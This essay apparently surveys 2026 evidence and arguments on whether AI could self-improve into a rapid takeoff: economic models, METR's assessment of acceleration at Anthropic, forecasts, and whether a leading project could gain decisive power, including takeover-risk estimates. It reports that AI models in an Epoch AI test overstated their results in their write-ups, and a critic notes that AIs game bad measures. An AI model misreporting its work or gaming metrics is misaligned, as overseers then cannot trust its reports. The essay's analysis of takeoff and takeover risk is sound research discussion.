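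Whitfill and Wu added this to a model much like the one above. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion still requires only that r be above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. An explosion then requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

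The estimate of the elasticity is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an explosion quite possible.

They then counted experiments close in size to the leading models, instead of raw computing power. Leading models have grown so much that the cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the shoe example.

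The same 27 data points therefore support opposite forecasts. The second estimate is less reliable because the companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, which implies that the number of large experiments never changed. But if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed the result.

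Small experiments offer a way round the bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts what will happen at full size, a company can run a thousand small tests for the price of one full-size test. But people already do this. A fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

People could also be a bottleneck if AI can't do some parts of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more AI research, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do. Running more copies of an AI is little help with a task that none of them can do, so the loop needs gains in capability as well as efficiency. The paper leaves out the computing power that experiments take, so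 its conditions for an explosion are incomplete.

### Training runs take time

An improved training method speeds up further AI research only after someone has trained a model with it. If every round of improvement needed a three-month training run, not even one round could finish within a four-week takeoff, whatever the value of r.

Eth and Davidson considered an AI that uses its discoveries to make training faster. If training efficiency doubles every round and the company uses the whole gain to save time, training takes three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and so on, and all the runs together fit into six months. But a company that uses the whole gain to shorten training can't also use it to train a bigger model. Training time would also eventually reach some minimum.

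The delay could be shorter if AI improved mainly through changes to finished models, such as extra training on particular skills. A takeoff lasting only weeks would have to rely heavily on such changes, at least at the start.

### Do ideas become too hard to find?

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then improve by several orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

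His central objection is that research gets harder as the easiest discoveries are used up. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as at the start.

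The model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so these figures are less damaging than they look. In the model, progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Chips doubled about 21 times in those years, so an 18-fold rise in effort means that each doubling was only about 14 percent harder than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 5. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. This doesn't show that r is above 1 for AI, because chips differ from software and chipmakers also had to build ever more expensive factories. The drug figures look much worse for the loop.

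Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent system will look for ways round an obstacle, whereas a pile of uranium won't push out the rod that is slowing it down. That is a reason to expect AI to overcome some bottlenecks, but not all of them within weeks. A permanent limit of ten times the present speed would rule out FOOM but still allow a very fast takeoff.

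He also objects that computing power has grown exponentially while performance has grown only linearly. Chess programs, for example, gain roughly the same number of rating points with each doubling of computing power. But this depends on the scale used to measure performance. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that each fixed gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. Neither scale is obviously right for intelligence, and how much research an AI can do matters more for the loop.

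Thorstad is more convincing when he addresses philosophers' arguments for an explosion. David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were still plentiful.

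Bostrom illustrated an intelligence explosion with a system that becomes twice as intelligent in 7.5 months, a thousand times as intelligent by month 17.9 and infinitely intelligent at month 18. This requires AI to become easier to improve as it gets smarter. Bostrom supported that assumption by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. In fact, the effort had risen steeply, which suggests that chips became harder to improve as they advanced.

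### Is today's loop strong enough?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to accelerate. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. But he argues that companies keep up the present pace only by spending exponentially more, and that they may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

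Naam's chart of the loop links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, a research group to which Cunningham and colleagues belong. Their paper shows which quantities an estimate like his depends on. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips. In their basic model this happens when

a + (b × d) > 1

Each letter is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The letter a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further discoveries, and it is low when ideas quickly get harder to find. The letter b is the effect of more capable AI on the rate of discoveries, and d is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capability.

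The answer depends heavily on a. Suppose that b × d is 0.1. If a is 0.5, the AI part of the loop has to become five times stronger to bring the total to 1. If a is 0.8, it only has to double. A modest difference in estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find can therefore greatly change how much stronger the AI part has to become.

Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation gives a much smaller gap than Naam's. They measured capability with an index that combines many AI tests. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise on this index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise has added about 9 percent since companies introduced coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs on their own. By this measure, the effect would have to be about 1.7 times as strong.

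The 9 percent figure is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation tentative. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

Both estimates put today's loop below the threshold, but it is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues found plenty of evidence that the 9 percent figure has been rising, and in November METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's progress over the past year was about twice as fast as before, as Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Even a loop below the threshold can speed up research a great deal as long as companies keep adding chips.

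### Can narrow progress become general?

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) answered critics of his prediction that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. One critic used AI at work every day and saw no sign of superintelligence. Patel agreed that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, but "it can't be my video editor".

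However, he argued that AI research resembles mathematics in that a computer can often check whether an attempt has worked. For example, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining poor at most other jobs. He expects such systems to make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The result would be AI that is as generally capable as a person and still improving rapidly.

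Another critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part is choosing what to measure. An AI that pursues a bad measure will learn to game it, and good measures depend on good data. Patel suggested tests that would be harder to game, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also pointed out that the best learning methods have spread far beyond their original use. The transformer, for example, began as a way to improve translation.

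Patel cited a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. This supports the critics less than it might seem to, because the data improved mainly when researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, work an AI researcher can do without being an expert in anything else.

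Patel's argument is strongest for skills that computers can check. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI may get better at improving algorithms faster than it becomes more broadly useful. An AI could score almost perfectly on every test its developers have written and still lack abilities that the tests don't cover. Seizing power would require many abilities of this kind, such as judging what people will do in new situations. Even if Patel is right, six years of progress in one year is much slower than FOOM.

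### What would a takeoff of weeks require?

Suppose it takes ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement in software, to go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI. Nobody knows the real number. If the first doubling takes six months and r is about 1.6, all ten take about two years.

A higher r is not enough to compress this progress into a few weeks. Even if ideas never got harder to find, each doubling would take half as long as the one before. The first would take six months, the next three months and the one after that six weeks, so the total would approach a year. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this case in 1985 with a first doubling of two years, which put the explosion at the end of year four. With a first doubling of six months, no value of r produces FOOM. Ideas would have to become easier to find as the software improved.

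A takeoff of weeks therefore needs a much faster start:

| Length of the first doubling | Speed compared with six months | r needed for ten doublings in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | The same | No value is high enough |
| Two weeks | 13 times | Practically infinite |
| Ten days | 18 times | 2.7 |
| One week | 26 times | 1.6 |
| Five days | 37 times | 1.3 |
| Three days | 61 times | Just over 1 |

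With the median r of 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden, software would initially have to improve about 40 times faster than one doubling every six months. That could happen if a company replaced a few thousand researchers with millions of fast AI copies almost overnight. But the company would still have the same number of chips for experiments, and it would have to cut the time between generations of AI from months to days.

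A takeoff can more easily fit into weeks if it is measured from a later starting point. At r = 2, the first nine doublings take more than 19 months, and all the remaining ones fit into four weeks. If AI reached human level only after those nine doublings, the rest of the takeoff would meet the definition of FOOM, provided that software could still improve far beyond that level. But people outside the company could notice the accelerating progress during the preceding months, unless the company kept it secret.

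## How fast are current systems accelerating AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied the company's internal records and concluded that it was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI now helps with the research. That is a big change, but far from a jump to superintelligence within weeks. Forecasters disagree about whether the speed-up will keep growing.

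### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It relied instead on the scores Anthropic supplied.

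METR's conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", whose results a computer or a language model can grade. METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on these tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Most of the team agreed with this conclusion.

Some of the evidence comes from an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic uses its own version of this index, which the research group Epoch AI designed. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Judging by benchmarks, Anthropic advanced about as far in one year as in the previous two, according to a METR comparison reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan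 and Huamani, 2026).

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

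The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Claude Mythos, a larger model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that hard to believe. A leap combined with faster progress is still possible, since the commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a leap at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits quite well.

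| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| A one-time leap at Mythos, then a steeper trend | 1.63 times after the leap |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

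METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

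Counts of lines of code are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines a day, but said this almost certainly overstated their real productivity gain. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

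The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that speed-up. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, but they did so by a similar amount, so Anthropic may simply have made the same advance later.

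This explanation fits the public scores and agrees with METR's view that AI was not the only cause in late 2025. METR believes that AI has since become the main reason the faster pace continues, but outsiders can't check its reasons. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

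Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about the split. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic underplayed its own progress, writing that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but suggested that those models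 might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Outside experts had expected less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold gain very unlikely. Such a gain would mean that Anthropic could do equally well without AI if all its technical staff could fit four hours of work into each hour. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose forecast Mowshowitz quotes, had expected AI to speed up progress by 15 to 30 percent this year.

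An assessment like this would have alerted the public to a FOOM too late. METR took eleven weeks, and a four-week takeoff could have started and finished in that time. At twice the old pace, AI advances as much in eleven weeks as it used to in about five months, which still leaves outsiders time to respond.

### OpenAI's training data

Another kind of evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and loss is the logarithm of the model's perplexity score. Pachocki argued that most other methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. He wanted AI companies to use loss as a common measure when agreeing on safety standards.

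Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, compared the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own computer code. They calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that predict loss from the size of a training run, predict a slowdown instead.

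A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that the models' capabilities improved seven times as fast. In the same data, loss hardly changed during years when OpenAI's models improved enormously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because o3 had received more reinforcement learning.

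Capability indexes have not shown the same sudden break in 2026. In a December 5 note, METR researchers proposed that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain the mismatch. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR reviewed this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual research.

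The cause of the faster fall is also disputed. The commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. OpenAI may have fixed old problems, applied several improvements at once and then used computing power that was already available. In that case the curve reflects delayed gains from ordinary human work, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data.

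Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes a curve for the company's own models that also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but stressed that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

Pachocki expects AI itself to matter more from now on. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's warning that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. The loss data are compatible with that forecast, but we can't tell from them how much of this year's progress came from AI.

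### What AI can't yet do alone

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI also tested directly whether AI can make a discovery about AI without human help. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let each run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

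In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These results are consistent with METR's finding. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described early "signs of life". In METR's account, AI mostly speeds up people who choose the questions and judge the answers. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested AI without those people. An AI that can write an experiment in an hour is much more useful with a researcher who knows which experiment to run.

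Both tests were small, and they may understate what a company can do with its own models. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing power on their AIs as ordinary users can. Still, a sudden takeoff that no human project could keep up with would require AI that finds important improvements by itself, and the tests showed only weak signs of that ability.

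### Why twice as fast is not FOOM

If AI research moves at a steady twice its old pace, ten years of progress takes five. Fitting that progress into four weeks would require a speedup of about 130 times. A steady twofold speedup is therefore far from FOOM, however disruptive it may be.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that the doubling is still much more significant than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. She reasons that researchers' work is only one of the things that make AI better, so doubling overall progress requires more than doubling what researchers get done.

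1. AI improves through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the size of the speed-up is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work. A two- to threefold increase in discovery therefore needs four to nine times as much work.
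3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers might need to get about ten times as much done.

A tenfold speedup is close to the figure of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in polls, though both numbers are rough. Cotra compares it to a company whose researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in one another's way.

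The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the tests of AI working alone. Suppose AI speeds up everything a researcher does except deciding what to try and judging the results. If those two tasks used to take more than a tenth of the researcher's time, the speedup can't reach tenfold, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. Either AI also helps a lot with judgment when a person is in charge, or the real speedup is smaller and something besides AI has contributed more than METR thinks.

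Cotra's model bears on the dispute about computing power. It treats extra work as a fairly good substitute for extra experiments. If extra work were useless without extra experiments, AI help could not have doubled Anthropic's progress without faster growth in its computing power. So if METR is right about the cause, the most pessimistic estimates of the computing bottleneck are wrong, at least at the present scale.

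Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation shows how this could happen and how much the result depends on one number. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after every one or two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

| Pace compared with before | Time at this pace if it doubles after one year's worth of progress | Time at this pace if it doubles after two years' worth |
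|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 times | 3 months | 6 months |
| 8 times | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| 16 times | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 32 times | 11 days | 3 weeks |

If the pace doubles after each year's worth of progress, the five stages take just under a year and deliver five years of progress at the old pace. If it doubles after each two years' worth, they take almost two years and deliver ten. The last stages would feel like FOOM to anyone who hadn't noticed the earlier ones, but the acceleration would have been visible for months by then. Neither column applies if the pace never doubles again.

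The record so far gives only weak evidence that progress is compounding. If each advance sped up the next, scores should rise at an ever-increasing rate. Nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's scores as following a roughly straight line until late 2025 and a steeper, roughly straight line afterward. There are too few models to rule out a gentle upward curve.

Diminishing returns also work against compounding. Cotra points out that the number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help them more and more just to maintain the new pace of progress. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see how thorough it was.

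### What forecasters expect

Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual takeoff in 2018, now thinks a very fast one may be close. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies do not slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of AI takeover in that year at around 10 percent, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

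His main reason is that a rapid intelligence explosion could begin before companies know how to control what it produces. He also fears that theft or leaks of the most advanced models would make it harder to slow down. His forecast fits his old view that progress is continuous, and a twelve-month climb would still be slower than FOOM.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have long held opposing views in this debate. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo's median forecast was four years until AI could do nearly all fully remote jobs, while Erdil's was 40. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over AI research first and then use the resulting speed to master everything else. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argues that research effort can't replace the enormous amounts of computing power behind most past advances, so automating research would not cause an intelligence explosion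 by itself.

Progress appears to have doubled without faster growth in training compute, so METR's result supports Kokotajlo on one point. Erdil mainly doubts that this can continue once the easy gains from more researcher time are gone, and the result does not settle that question.

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In December 2025 the group delayed its forecast date for the full automation of coding by about three years, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's finding counts against that revision. Mowshowitz calculates that the measured speed-up is several months ahead of the original scenario, and Cotra thinks it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI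 2027* team, have projected.

In February 2026, Kwa used a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model and projected that AI research would be 99 percent automated in about 2032. After METR's assessment, the researcher Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His method assumes that the last few tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, but the results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues give reason to doubt that.

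A panel assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates. For its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. It was also forecasting a harder milestone than Todd or Kwa, because falling short in a single occupation would be enough to delay the date. AI could do nearly all AI research in 2028 and still fall short of the best lawyers or teachers for years, unless the faster research quickly closed those gaps.

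In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by what AI can do. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks a computer can check and how well it does on open-ended ones.

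The evidence from 2026 supports them on that chasm. METR measured its doubling on tasks with clear answers, and agents failed at open-ended research. Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Slowing revenue growth is roughly what one would expect if organizations are slow to use better AI. But slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow a loop inside an AI company, which can use its own model for research as soon as the model is ready. If AI becomes able to choose good research questions, their argument gives much less reason to expect a gradual takeoff.

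### What would settle it by the end of 2027?

It would be most informative to repeat METR's measurement in late 2027 and collect figures for computing power and staff. If progress is then at least four times as fast as its old pace, without matching growth in computing power or staff, the acceleration is compounding and Christiano's and Cotra's concerns are well founded. If progress is still about twice as fast, AI is helping only enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A fall back toward the old pace would suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI had each made a one-time gain. METR's present method could distinguish four times the old pace from twice, but probably not 2.5 times from twice.

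A second test would show whether the research still depends on people. Epoch AI could test new models against another human-invented training method that they have never seen. A model that found an equally good method without help would have the ability that agents lacked in 2026, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's chasm would be closing in AI research. If the models still achieved only a small part of the human method's gain, a takeoff without human researchers would look much less likely in the near term, even if benchmark scores kept rising quickly.

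Christiano's one-in-three estimate applies only if the companies don't choose to slow down, so a year of slow progress after a deliberate slowdown would not count against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down, and Pachocki has proposed limits that a company would not cross until it could monitor its models well enough.

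## Would a fast-improving AI gain decisive power over everyone else?

The FOOM scenario conflates getting far ahead of everyone else with gaining control over them. A fast takeoff could put one project far ahead of its rivals. But control also requires money, computers, weapons and factories, and an AI can't speed up getting all of these as much as it speeds up its own research.

### How a head start grows

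Bostrom argued for a single winner by comparing the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff. According to Katja Grace's summary, he gave historical examples in which the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. If a takeoff lasts four weeks, a project with a three-month head start finishes before its nearest rival begins. If it lasts two years, the rival is 21 months into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. Bostrom thought the leader could still be far more capable at that point, because most of the progress in an accelerating takeoff comes near the end.

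Suppose the leader automates its research three months before its rival, and its progress then speeds up tenfold. By the time the rival starts to do the same, the leader has made 30 months of ordinary progress. At a twofold speed-up, it has made only six months' worth. The gap is the head start multiplied by the speed-up:

| Head start | Gap at 2 times the ordinary pace | Gap at 10 times | Gap at 100 times |
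|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2 months | 10 months | 8 years |
| Three months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| One year | 2 years | 10 years | 100 years |

Once the rival speeds up too, it reaches each level of ability three months after the leader did. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect any gap to keep growing once AI does the research. In this simple model, the gap grows only while the leader is still accelerating. At a steady tenfold pace, it stays at 30 months of progress at the original pace. If software reaches a ceiling, the rival catches up three months after the leader gets there.

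In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) suggested that a decisive lead would be about thirty years of progress at the pace of the industrial era. By his rough estimate, Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If technology advanced 10 times faster than it did then, a lead of three years would be enough, and at 100 times faster, about four months would be. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual takeoff.

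The comparison with Germany in 1939 overstates the leader's advantage, because Germany had already built its tanks and aircraft. An AI project with thirty years' worth of better designs would still have to build them. A tenfold speed-up in AI research also would not necessarily speed up the rest of technology tenfold.

Christiano raised a different objection in 2014, in a reply that Grace published with her summary. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, and would still produce only a modest share of world output. A company that spends $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold increase to reach the same size. He also allowed that the value of different resources might change abruptly. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01 percent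 of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent.

Kokotajlo answered that a leader doesn't have to out-invent everyone else combined, because it can use whatever others publish and keep its own discoveries secret. If every project does this, the one that makes secret discoveries fastest pulls ahead, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. The argument depends on those discoveries staying secret. Kokotajlo noted that England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading, though he thought an AI project would leak less than a whole economy.

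### How far ahead is the leader now?

The leading companies' models are very close in capability. On November 11, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's capability index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Eight days later, *AI #195* reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it (Mowshowitz, 2026). Google is not far behind. Its Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 in October, according to an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Which company leads also depends on the subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Fable 5.1 was still ahead of GPT-6 Astra at programming (Lee).

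Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so that anyone can download and run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, which matters more for a takeover.

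At the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic, a three-month lag equals six months of progress at the old pace, which is far less than thirty years.

These comparisons cover only released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff, and a company that did so could build a lead that no public index would show.

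Computing power is much less evenly spread than ability. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A rival with equally good software but far fewer chips could run fewer AI researchers and would probably fall behind.

### Can the leader keep its lead?

Copying a discovery is usually easier than making it. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of the leader's model, as long as the leader sells access to it. A leader that keeps its best model private avoids this but gives up the income. Kokotajlo thought investors or a government might support such a company for about five years.

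Theft is harder to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand a top-priority attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies generally reach level two or three. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes frontier AI research as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts.

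In his interview with Patel, Christiano argued that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion.

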